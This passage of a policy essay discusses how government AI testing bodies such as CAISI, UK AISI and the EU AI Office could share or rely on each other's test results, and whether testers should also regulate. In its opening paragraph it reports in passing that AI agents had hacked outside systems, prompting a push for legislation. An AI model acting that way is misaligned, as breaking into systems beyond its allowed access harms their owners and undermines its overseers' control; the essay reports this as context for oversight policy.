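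Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggests another explanation for the timing. He told Transformer that policy sometimes changes slowly and then moves in short bursts, perhaps after "some scary thing happens". The senators' push for a vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits this, since it came after AI agents had hacked outside systems. If Bullock is right, voluntary testing may affect a law's contents more than when it passes, because the testers can tell legislators which requirements would work.

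### Whether one government's tests could count for another

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that developers will resist giving each institute access in a different way, or waiting through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. If each of the ten founding members of the international network of institutes tested a model for 30 days in turn, testing would take 300 days. Parallel tests would avoid most of that delay but would give many more people access to an unreleased model.

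The paper suggests that institutes could specialise. One might study how models work internally while another measures how much models help people with biology. This would save effort only if governments accepted results from each other's institutes.

In other industries, national bodies that accredit laboratories and certifiers can already join mutual recognition arrangements under two international organisations, IAF and ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI governance, gives credit for membership, cooperation agreements, joint investigations and rules that cover foreign AI services. These help, but a country could have all of them and still refuse to accept another country's test of a frontier model.

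Agreeing on what counts as good evidence is harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It finds that governments emphasise different aspects of safety and use different standards of evidence, and that the lack of standard test methods makes results hard to reproduce. It recommends common protocols, shared collections of benchmarks and incident data, and modular templates that would let developers select the parts each government requires.

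CAISI and UK AISI are closest to being able to rely on each other's test results. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench scores in CAISI's own report and in their joint report were similar enough that either government could reasonably rely on the other's score. But a good hacking test covers only one of the four risks that the EU's Code requires developers to assess. A test with the safeguards off also can't show whether the version on sale is well protected. The AI Office could not rely on an NSA result if it couldn't see the test.

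Governments should find it easier to accept each other's measurements than each other's decisions. A model's ability to break into a particular network is the same in London and Brussels, but whether it is acceptable to sell that model depends on local law, the safeguards and how much risk the government will tolerate. Even sharing measurements requires some political trust. Washington's September request showed how quickly a close ally could lose early access, although the administration reportedly reversed the request in October.

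### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

Developers give a tester better information when they trust it. A company has more reason to hand over an unfinished model or admit a weakness in its safeguards if the tester can't fine it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026. It might have been less keen to do so if CAISI could block its products.

Government testers may need to work even more closely with AI companies. Taylor, who helped assemble the US government's original testing team, wrote in Tech Policy Press that "what we got wrong was placement". The government needed evaluators working inside and alongside the companies, but the team lacked the money and access for that. This could give testers a much better view of models in development. It would also make them dependent on the staff they were assessing, which is a good reason not to let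 the testers decide whether a company has broken the law.

The argument for having one body both test and regulate is that test results reach someone who can act on them. In the car industry, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But a car regulator can buy the cars it tests, whereas an AI regulator needs the developer's consent or a legal right of access to test an unreleased closed model.

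A combined body also makes better use of scarce experts. The EU's AI Office has so few safety specialists that splitting them between two agencies would probably leave both too weak. A combined body can also compel a company that stops cooperating to resume, which UK AISI could not do in September.

A tester can be separate from the regulator and still lack independence. UK AISI relies on developers for access, and CAISI's staff now reportedly answer informally to a White House office. A tester needs protection from both developers and political appointees, including a secure budget and the right to publish its main findings under its own name.

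For a government with enough experts, the best arrangement seems to be a separate tester and regulator, linked by law. The regulator could require developers to give the tester access, and would have to respond to serious findings by a deadline. The law could protect developers from fines for weaknesses they report themselves and then fix. Developers would probably be somewhat more guarded with this tester than with one whose findings no regulator had to respond to. But they already take a similar risk with CAISI, which belongs to the same department that imposed the export controls on Anthropic.
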